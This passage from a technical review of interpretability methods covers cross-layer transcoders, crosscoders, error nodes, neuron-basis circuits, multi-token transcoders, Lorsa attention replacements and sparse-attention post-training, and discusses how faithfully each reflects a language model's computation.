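zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. The estimate of a layer's MLP output adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗzₖ, with k from 1 to l

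A feature at the first of 17 MLP layers therefore has one reading vector and 17 writing vectors. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise a loss with two parts:

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the true MLP outputs yₗ. The second penalises active features. dᵢ is all of feature i's writing vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features.

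Ameisen and colleagues wanted such features because transformers write the same information at multiple layers. The residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so old information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers write it again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph of their 18-layer model made with ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1.

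*Crosscoders* are the wider family. A typical crosscoder reads from several layers as well as writing to several, and has one shared list of features u:

u = σ(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗu

where aₗ is the activation vector at layer l and âₗ is its reconstruction. Some crosscoders rebuild the layers they read, some predict later layers from earlier ones, and some share one list of features between two models to show how the models differ.

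Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders assume that a model can spread one feature over several layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. Suppose ten neurons together recognise Copenhagen. If none of them uses another's output, it makes no difference whether they are in one layer or ten, and describing them as one feature loses nothing. But that description is wrong if one of the neurons does depend on another.

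### Error nodes

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active, and its error was 21.7 per cent. These errors add up from layer to layer, which helps explain why the replacement for the 18-layer model matched that model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts.

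In an attribution graph, whatever the dictionary does not reconstruct at a given layer and token becomes an *error node*. An error node has edges to later features but no incoming edges, so someone tracing a prediction backwards has to stop there. The graph shows that the node influenced the prediction, but not what it represents or where it came from.

Error nodes can dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, and disguised the request with misspellings and random capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They find this unsurprising because the prompt looks little like the dictionary's training text. But auditors are especially likely to need explanations for prompts like this one.

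The researchers measure the effect of reconstruction error with two scores. The *completeness score* is the share of the important nodes' input that does not come from errors. The stricter *replacement score* measures how much of the influence on the output traces all the way back to the words of the prompt. On one example prompt, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

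Shorter paths could explain much of that difference. If 80 per cent of every node's input is free of error, a path with two steps keeps 64 per cent of its influence and one with four steps keeps 41 per cent. On an analogy prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. So a graph can get a better replacement score by having fewer steps, whether or not the model skips those steps.

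The graphs also leave out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question it should have declined, it may be because something kept the "can't answer" features inactive, which a graph of active features cannot show.

### Disturbing the model and its imitation

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a local replacement model works like the original. They made the same change to both at one token, for example to an early feature, and compared the effects on later layers with attention frozen.

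One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the largest dictionary, the appendix reports a similarity between 0.6 and 0.8. The similarity fell with each further layer. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but did slightly worse on this test, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary works the way the model does.

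The graph is more accurate about individual links. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Some of the published interventions are less informative than they look. If researchers suppress feature A and freeze attention, its direct effect on feature B will almost certainly agree with the graph, because both follow from the same fixed weights. A real test of the graph is whether the change in B then affects feature C as predicted.

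### How two steps become one

Suppose a model computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND x₃, where each input is 0 or 1. Its first MLP layer works out the part in brackets and writes the result, h, to the residual stream. Its second layer combines h with x₃:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h + x₃ − 1)

A dictionary can copy this with one feature per layer. But a cross-layer transcoder can also do everything with two features at the first layer:

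f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes 1 to h and 1 to y

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1), which writes 1 to h

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | h | y | Active features, one per layer | Active features, both at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 (f) |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (g) |
| any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both layers perfectly on all eight inputs. The dictionary with f and g is sparser, but its graph is wrong. It shows all three inputs leading straight to y and no link from h to y. But if we delete h from the model before the second layer reads it, y falls from 1 to 0 when all the inputs are 1.

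The sparsity penalty favours the wrong graph. When all three inputs are 1, two separate features of strength 1 have a combined size of 2. Feature f has two writing vectors of length 1, which have length √2, or about 1.41, when concatenated. In general, writing to N layers increases the penalised size by a factor of √N, while using N separate features increases it by a factor of N. The tanh increases the advantage of a single feature, because even a strong feature adds at most 1 to the penalty, however many layers it writes to.

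*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows that training does find such shortcuts. Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways either pair of inputs can differ, and one neuron in the second layer checks that both pairs differ. They then trained an ordinary transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

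Both transcoders rebuilt the network's activations perfectly. The ordinary transcoder used its second-layer features to combine the intermediate results, as the network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder never activated a second-layer feature. Its eight working features, all in the first layer, amounted to a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly to the second layer, while the other four recognised a pair that did not differ. The researchers confirmed that cutting the connection between the network's two layers breaks the network, so the network needs the step that the cross-layer transcoder skipped.

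Error nodes show in the graph what remains unexplained, but the reconstruction score hides a skipped step because it counts the second layer as fully explained.

One commenter on the post noted that a single layer is enough to compute this function and asked whether the difference matters. Lange and colleagues answer that a transcoder is supposed to reveal how the model does the task. Another commenter cares about the difference only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That is a reasonable standard, and the shortcut can fail it. In the AND example, the model outputs 1 on the input (0, 0, 2), but the dictionary with f and g outputs 0. A lookup table is much easier to learn for 16 inputs than for language, so the toy network shows that the problem can occur but is weak evidence of how common it is.

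### Signs of collapse in GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the ordinary one had similar numbers throughout. They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and found that nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers with the cross-layer version, whereas the contribution grew steadily with depth with the ordinary version.

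These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show whether a cross-layer transcoder is taking a harmful shortcut or harmlessly merging repeated features, as it is designed to do. Moving seven Copenhagen features to layer 1 would also make the early layers busier.

In the ordinary transcoder's graph for the Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph cannot show this, and that it is unfaithful to the extent that the model itself works that way.

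The strongest case is a sentence from the MIT licence, a standard free-software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The ordinary transcoder's graph has two groups of late features. One favours forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and favours another such verb. This graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with a little memorised text. The cross-layer transcoder's graph has no counterpart to the verb-list group and links the prediction mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests memorisation alone.

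The verb-list features also activate outside the licence. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new texts with such lists, and in none of 20 texts without them. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. This shows that the features' directions affect the form of the verb, but not how the model normally arrives at "sell". Lange and colleagues concede that the cross-layer graph could be right in this instance. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they call their evidence from real models preliminary.

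Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to other layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the model's own computation. But a feature that the model itself spreads over several layers would not match a single neuron either, so this result is ambiguous in the same way.

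The best test is to cut the link between two layers for one feature. The behaviour should fail if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result, and survive if the layers merely repeat each other. Lange and colleagues also suggest changes to training, which they had not yet tested, such as penalising each layer's writing vectors separately or letting a feature write only to the next five layers or so. A commenter who tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers, perhaps because the tanh still makes the penalty smaller for one strong feature than for two.

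### Unfaithful transcoders within one layer

Ordinary transcoders are a doubtful standard of comparison, because sparsity can also make them learn the wrong computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, studies transcoders trained to imitate a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The layer uses two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder normally learns the same solution.

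Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 in the rest, make up 5 per cent of the training data. The faithful solution needs three active features for that input. The transcoder instead learned a feature that detects the whole input and writes the whole answer, although the layer processes this input like any other. Such features appeared only when the data contained the repeated input and training rewarded sparsity.

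This matters for the MIT licence, which appears in many text collections. Training a dictionary on such text can favour memorising the licence even if the model relies partly on grammar. The cross-layer graph is therefore less convincing as evidence that the model relies purely on memorisation, although the ordinary transcoder could also have memorised parts of the licence.

The note also proposes penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. For absolute values, each output responds only to its own input, but the memorised feature makes all three outputs respond to all three inputs. When Olah added the penalty, the memorised feature disappeared. But Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a language model. If superposition spreads a feature over ten neurons that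 also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian also contains the connections for those other features, and a clean description should leave them out.

### Several features at one neuron

Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error would not explain what happens when several features drive the same neuron. *Compact proofs* are a way to measure this gap in understanding. Running a model on every example in a dataset gives its exact loss, but this is slow. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove a bound close to that loss with less computation, so the quality of a short proof measures how well they understand it.

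*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works out what such a proof would look like using only a model's crosscoder features. The nonlinear steps are the difficult part. Suppose one feature pushes a neuron up by 3 and another pushes it down by 2. ReLU gives 1 for the two together, but 3 for the first alone and 0 for the second alone. The proof considers only the largest feature at each neuron and adds the size of everything it ignored, here 2, to its margin of error. The study measures how much two features interact by multiplying this ignored amount by the size of the neuron's output weights.

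The study applied the measure to a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. In a standard crosscoder, the largest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of the total push on a neuron. When the researchers kept only the largest feature for each neuron in one MLP layer, they retained 10 per cent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered. Knowing the features separately therefore explains little of what this layer computes from them.

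Training a crosscoder with a penalty on interactions can raise the largest feature's share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. One penalised crosscoder retained 63 per cent of the recovered performance with a single feature per neuron. Automated descriptions of the features in a more strongly penalised crosscoder were about as accurate as before, but that crosscoder recovered only half as much performance. Since the model was the same throughout, part of the interaction in standard crosscoders must come from the choice of features.

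The proofs don't yet work. For a whole model, the errors are so large that the bound is uninformative, and the explicit measure covers only MLP layers, not attention or normalisation. The crosscoder also describes the deeper layers poorly. Even with all its features in place, it recovered over 90 per cent of the performance in the first layer but only 13 per cent in the last.

### Going back to neurons

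Dictionaries became popular because neurons seemed too polysemantic to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Many of these comparisons used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons. Like the residual stream, that vector has no built-in favoured coordinates, whereas the neurons' activations do. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output entries.

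The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all the others to their average activations. Suppose the model normally favours "are" over "is" by 4 points and has no preference when every neuron is set to its average. A set of kept neurons that restores 3.8 of those points scores 0.95. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and sparse autoencoder features did no better.

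The faithfulness score only measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's preference. The ranking also freezes attention, as circuit tracing with transcoders does, while the attention layers keep running during the test. The sentences follow four simple templates. The result shows that a small circuit does not require a dictionary, at least for this task, but it doesn't show that a person can understand the 200 neurons.

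In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They traced 257 relevant neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. When they altered the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital. The intermediate step is therefore visible without a dictionary. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a graph of neurons cannot skip steps the way a cross-layer feature can.

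The labels are only approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatic description. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, and the explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons performed clearly worse than their dictionaries, but they had simply set weakly active neurons to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski got similarly poor results when they did the same. Their neurons beat transcoders only with the linear map that corrects the neurons' combined output. They trained this map partly to match the original model's predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. This difference in training may explain some of the neurons'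 lead, and giving the transcoder the same correction would make the comparison fairer.

They also tried a *skip connection*, a second linear map that goes directly from an MLP layer's input x to its estimated output:

ŷ = Ry + Sx + b

Here y is the output of the most active neurons alone, R is the correcting map and S is the skip connection. S computes the part of the layer's output that is a linear function of its input, so no neuron or feature has to represent it. Adding S made the reconstruction more accurate but did not improve the replacement model's predictions. This suggests that some of the error in other dictionaries is harmless too.

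However, a replacement model with a skip connection is not made only of readable parts. In Gemma 3 4B, whose stream has 2,560 dimensions, S and R each contain about 6.6 million numbers. Their effects are linear and easy to calculate, but none of the numbers belongs to a named feature.

The main dispute is over the features that do not resemble neurons. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's own. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the others reached only 0.05. With one training method, many of the others had also stayed close to their random starting values. If superposition blurs the Jacobian, as Olah expects, the low similarity is weaker evidence against these features than it seems. Whether features are stable across training runs also depends on the training method. With JumpReLU, about 67,000 features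 reappeared when Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the training from a different starting point, but only about 13,000 features were neuron features. The researchers do not explain the other stable features.

Some of these features seem to separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and the transcoder combines a few neurons into a feature that responds only to red. A dictionary adds less where the neurons are already clear, as in many late layers, and it takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take more than 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Researchers who want shorter graphs can instead trace the neurons first and then group the repetitive ones, which keeps a record of the links between layers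 that a cross-layer feature would remove.

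## Sparse attention and attention features: readable attention and the layers around it

Work on transcoders, crosscoders and neuron circuits describes MLP layers and treats attention as a separate problem. Other researchers start with attention, either by rewriting a trained model's attention layers as sparse features or by training the model to attend to far fewer tokens. The sparse features explain fairly well what information attention copies, but they explain much less about why it attends to particular tokens. Training for sparser attention leaves fewer links between tokens to explain, but nobody has checked whether the rest of the model becomes more complicated to compensate.

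### Three phrases in two heads

An *attention feature* is a rule for moving one piece of information, such as "if the current word is 'in' and an earlier word was 'keep', favour 'mind'". Attention would be easy to interpret if each head carried out one such rule. The *attention superposition* hypothesis is that one feature can instead span several heads, and one head can help carry out several features.

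The phrases "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep under wraps" show how this could work. A single head that copies from "keep" can't complete even two of them correctly, because it copies the same thing whatever the current word is. Attention only makes that contribution larger or smaller, so the same ending always scores highest.

Two heads can handle all three phrases. Suppose each head attends fully either to "keep" or to a token that contributes nothing. When the first head attends to "keep", it adds 4 to the score of "mind", −4 to "bay" and 2 to "wraps". When the second head attends to "keep", it adds −4, 4 and 2 to the same scores.

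| Current word | First head attends to "keep" | Second head attends to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | yes | no | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| at | no | yes | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| under | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model completes each phrase correctly, although there are more phrases than heads. Someone who studied only the first head would see it attend to "keep" after both "in" and "under", and would find no single rule. Removing the second head would make the model complete "keep under" with "mind". More phrases would fit if the heads used intermediate attention weights, but the model would then favor the right word by a smaller margin. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite a constructed case with five attention features in two heads.

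### Do trained models share heads this way?

Toy models can learn to share attention heads when they have too few. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studied small attention models that learn several regression tasks from examples in the prompt. When a model had two heads per task, each task got its own pair, but when it had three heads for two tasks, all three contributed to both. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers evidence from a small transformer that is more tentative. The transformer's second-layer heads behaved alike on average but often differed on a given text, and their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects.

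In language models, several heads often seem to do the same job. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) suggests that this may be a sign of attention superposition, but the heads could also be duplicates. The paper also notes that the discoverers of an early toy example of attention superposition later concluded that it was not quite one. Models may also use many heads to reduce interference. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing the relations between items among several heads has this effect when a narrow residual stream has to represent many items.

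*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a more specific example, a feature with a simple meaning that no single head provides. The feature, found in an attention layer's output, was active in questions that begin with "Which". Three heads each accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in its activation, and together they were clearly copying from the word "Which". For strong activations, that word explained over 95 per cent of the variation.

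### Multi-token transcoders

If features span several heads, a method for finding them should be able to combine heads. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described the *multi-token transcoder*, which imitates an attention layer much as an ordinary transcoder imitates an MLP layer. An encoder computes how active feature i is at each earlier position j, written zᵢ(xⱼ). The feature then travels to the current position p along a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns, and a decoder writes its direction dᵢ there:

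ŷₚ = Σᵢ dᵢ Σⱼ (Σₕ ℓᵢₕ Aʰₚⱼ) zᵢ(xⱼ)

Here Aʰₚⱼ is head h's attention from p to j, and the learned numbers ℓᵢₕ are the feature's loadings. In the example above, the feature for "mind" has loadings of 4 and −4. Its combined attention to "keep" is 4 from "in", −4 from "at" and 0 from "under", so it is higher from "in" than from "at" or "under", which is not true of either head alone. An additional pattern lets a feature stay at its own token, which is useful for imitating MLP computation as well.

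Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and changed sign after the negation. Features that continued repeated text had similar loadings, mostly on heads already known for that behaviour.

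They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and more of its active features linked tokens that seemed unrelated. This supports attention superposition, although choosing a single head for each feature may also make training harder. A similar comparison suggests that attention features span layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

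Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, and they describe the accuracy of multi-token transcoders mainly by comparison with other versions. The larger limitation is that the method takes its attention patterns from the original model. It can describe which positions a feature moves between and what the feature carries, but the QK circuit that produced those patterns remains as opaque as before.

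The team tried to fill this gap with "QK diagonalization". They gave queries and keys their own sparse features and let each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same index. With one-dimensional features, they could not get the error in the attention pattern down to about 25 per cent while keeping the number of active features well below the dimension of the head. About a thousand features for repeated text accounted for nearly all of the pattern that the method reproduced, and adding more features did not help. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional features may be unable to describe how attention patterns form.

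### Lorsa simplifies only half of each head

Before multi-token transcoders, the same team had tried to train a wide attention layer whose many heads would each have simple QK and OV circuits. They found some interpretable heads but could not solve the training problems. He and colleagues got a similar idea to work by simplifying only the OV circuit. In their *low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, each head reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, o:

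zₚ = Σⱼ Aₚⱼ (v · xⱼ)

The head adds zₚ · o to the output if its activation is among the largest in the layer. In each layer of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active.

A Lorsa head's activation is a sum over earlier tokens, so each token's contribution can be read off exactly. In Llama, these heads show how attention collects the numbers in "36+62=". For the first number, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those that end in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. This explains how the numbers reach the last position, but not how the model adds them.

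In an automated test, descriptions of Lorsa heads did better than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. He and colleagues also traced the Lorsa heads in Pythia back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. They report elsewhere in the paper that only about 25 per cent of attention features span several heads, so the proportion that do is uncertain. It also depends on how Lorsa happened to divide the layer.

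Lorsa reconstructs attention output well but incompletely. In one set of tests, it left about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained, and its error was generally higher than that of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. The comparison favours the autoencoder because it receives the output it has to rebuild, while Lorsa has to predict that output from the layer's input. Most Lorsa heads are never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) argues that attention outputs are generally difficult for sparse dictionaries because they vary in relatively few dimensions, and proposes starting each Lorsa head in a part of the space that an original head uses.

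The QK circuits are no simpler than before. When He and colleagues gave them fewer dimensions than the original heads had, the reconstruction became much worse. To limit the resources needed, they made groups of Lorsa heads share a QK circuit, so the replacement for a Pythia layer has 96 QK circuits, each with as many dimensions as one of the original 12. They acknowledge that this sharing makes it doubtful whether one can understand Lorsa heads independently.

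Researchers can still explain particular attention choices by asking which features matter on the query and key sides. For example, one Lorsa head in Pythia attends from a word such as "thank" or "with" to a "you" that followed the same word earlier, and copies that "you". The features on the query and key sides match this pattern. The head's contribution comes almost equally from two of the original heads.

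But explaining Lorsa's attention may not explain the model's attention, because Lorsa learns its own QK circuits. When He and colleagues fixed these to the original ones, the unexplained variance rose from 11.2 to 12.4 per cent, so the learned circuits differ from the model's in ways that improve the imitation. They may separate rules that the original heads mix, as intended, or they may find another way to predict the same output. To help decide between these possibilities, researchers could change a feature that supposedly attracts a Lorsa head's attention and check whether the corresponding original heads attend elsewhere. Multi-token transcoders avoid this problem by using the original attention patterns, but they don't explain those patterns.

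As with transcoders, whatever these methods don't explain about the QK circuits or the attention output is an unexplained remainder.

### Training a model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They start with a finished model and continue training it with a gate on every connection between two tokens. If q is the query at position i and k is the key at position j, the gate Gᵢⱼ is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function. The head's output becomes

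Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector at position j. A closed gate blocks its connection completely, and the remaining attention weights are not scaled up to make up for it. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head outputs 0.6v₁. If all three are closed, it outputs nothing.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss L below a chosen limit τ:

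minimise Σ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), subject to L ≤ τ

The sum runs over all heads and pairs of tokens. An automatically adjusted weight balances the two aims. Training puts more pressure on the gates when the loss is below the limit, and more on prediction when the loss is above it.

| Model | Original loss | Loss limit | Open connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
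| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. Loss increases of 0.02 and 0.04 raise perplexity by about 2 and 4 per cent respectively. The true increase could be larger, since an ordinary model with the same extra training might have improved. Draye and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training dense and sparse versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same long texts. The sparse version kept about 0.4 per cent of its connections, reached a comparable loss, and did as well as the dense one on two tests of finding a detail in a long text.

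Some of the closed connections probably did little anyway. In an ordinary transformer, a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to copy often attends to the first token. The gates make this unnecessary. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token is about zero from the sixth layer onwards, while in the original it stays high.

### Fewer heads and fewer pairs

The remaining connections are easier to study. When the model has to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, it takes 61 heads to account for 90 per cent of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only 9 in the sparse version. On four other tests across the two models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

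Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built attribution graphs. An edge between features at two different tokens has to pass through attention, so they measured how many heads and query–key pairs (one head's connection between two particular tokens) carry it. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90 per cent of an edge's attribution. Calculating these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours.

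The number of pairs falls partly by design, because the sparse model has few open connections and a closed one contributes exactly zero. The drop in the number of heads is less automatic, since each head could have kept a few connections. Neither figure measures whether a person can understand the remaining heads.

For the text "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carry 80 per cent of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues traced the features behind the five heads' queries and keys to find out why they attend to "large". Features for quoted words mainly affect the queries, while features for "large" and "opposite" drive the keys. They say this agrees with Kamath and colleagues, who studied a French version of the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But in that study the "opposite"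 features acted on the query side, and weakening them made the model suggest synonyms of "small" instead of "big". The two models may well use different mechanisms, and Draye and colleagues did not report a similar intervention.

Sparse attention leaves fewer QK decisions to explain, but each one still needs its own analysis, and the matrices that compute queries and keys are not sparse. Adding the same amount to all of a head's scores does not change a softmax's output, but it can open or close gates, so the QK circuit must now determine whether a head attends to anything as well as where it attends.

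### An untested displacement

The sparse model's MLP layers may have taken over work that attention used to do. Draye and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights and adjusted both the attention and MLP layers in OLMo. According to the abstract, the simpler circuits contain fewer attention heads and MLPs, but the reported counts cover only heads and their connections. The researchers did not measure whether the MLP layers or the residual stream became harder to interpret, so we don't know whether uninterpretable computation moved there.

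There is evidence that computation moved between heads. On two tasks, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The strongest connections within matching heads overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues conclude that training "reorganised" the computation rather than only removing unimportant connections. They regard this reorganisation as the purpose of the method, which is reasonable if one wants a simpler model, but it also means that the sparse model's circuits are not a reliable guide to the original's.

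Uninterpretable computation could also move into the residual stream. A single open connection can still carry a vector with dozens of dimensions, so a model with fewer connections could pack more features into each one. The graph would look simpler even though the copied vectors contained more superposition.

The two sets of cross-layer transcoders are a starting point for testing whether work moved into the sparse model's MLP layers. Both graphs reportedly achieved replacement scores above 80 per cent, so those layers did not become impossible to describe. But this is only a threshold, and a proper test would compare the transcoders' reconstruction errors at the same number of active features. It should include a third model with the same extra training but no pressure on its gates, since Zhang's experiments with vision transformers showed how much further training alone can change. A second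 test would freeze the MLP weights and train only the attention layers. If the model still reached the same sparsity and loss, it would not have needed to move any work into the MLP weights.

### Replacing both kinds of layer

A single graph could in principle explain attention and MLP layers together if readable imitations replaced both. He et al. combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and obtained a clear graph of how the model continues repeated text, but the model was too weak to show more interesting behaviour.

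Their research group, OpenMOSS, has since built what it calls a *complete replacement model* for Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa in place of attention and transcoders in place of the MLP layers. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that the public website Neuronpedia can draw this model's graphs. For each Lorsa head, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most to the head's attention, individually and in pairs. The graphs therefore cover all the main steps, including the QK circuits. However, neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's page for the model gives the replacement's reconstruction error or how often it predicts the same token as Qwen.

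Those figures matter because errors accumulate, which is why Kamath and colleagues set such combinations aside. Each imitation adds its own error to the residual stream, and later layers take the total as input. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 in some direction and a later MLP layer removes 9, which leaves 1. If each imitation is off by a tenth, it still explains 99 per cent of the variance in its own layer's output, but the two errors are 1 and 0.9. If these are independent, they typically combine to about 1.3, which is larger than the 1 that remains.

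A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream can learn to reconstruct the stream directly, without carrying over earlier errors, but it still introduces errors of its own. Shi and colleagues describe circuits of sparse features in which deleting the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features worked only with the unexplained part in place.

Adding attention features may also reveal less than hoped. Jermyn and colleagues combined cross-layer transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. The resulting graphs showed the layer and token at which attention had acted, which transcoders alone cannot show. But many of the new features resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from them, and the new features did not explain how the attention patterns formed.
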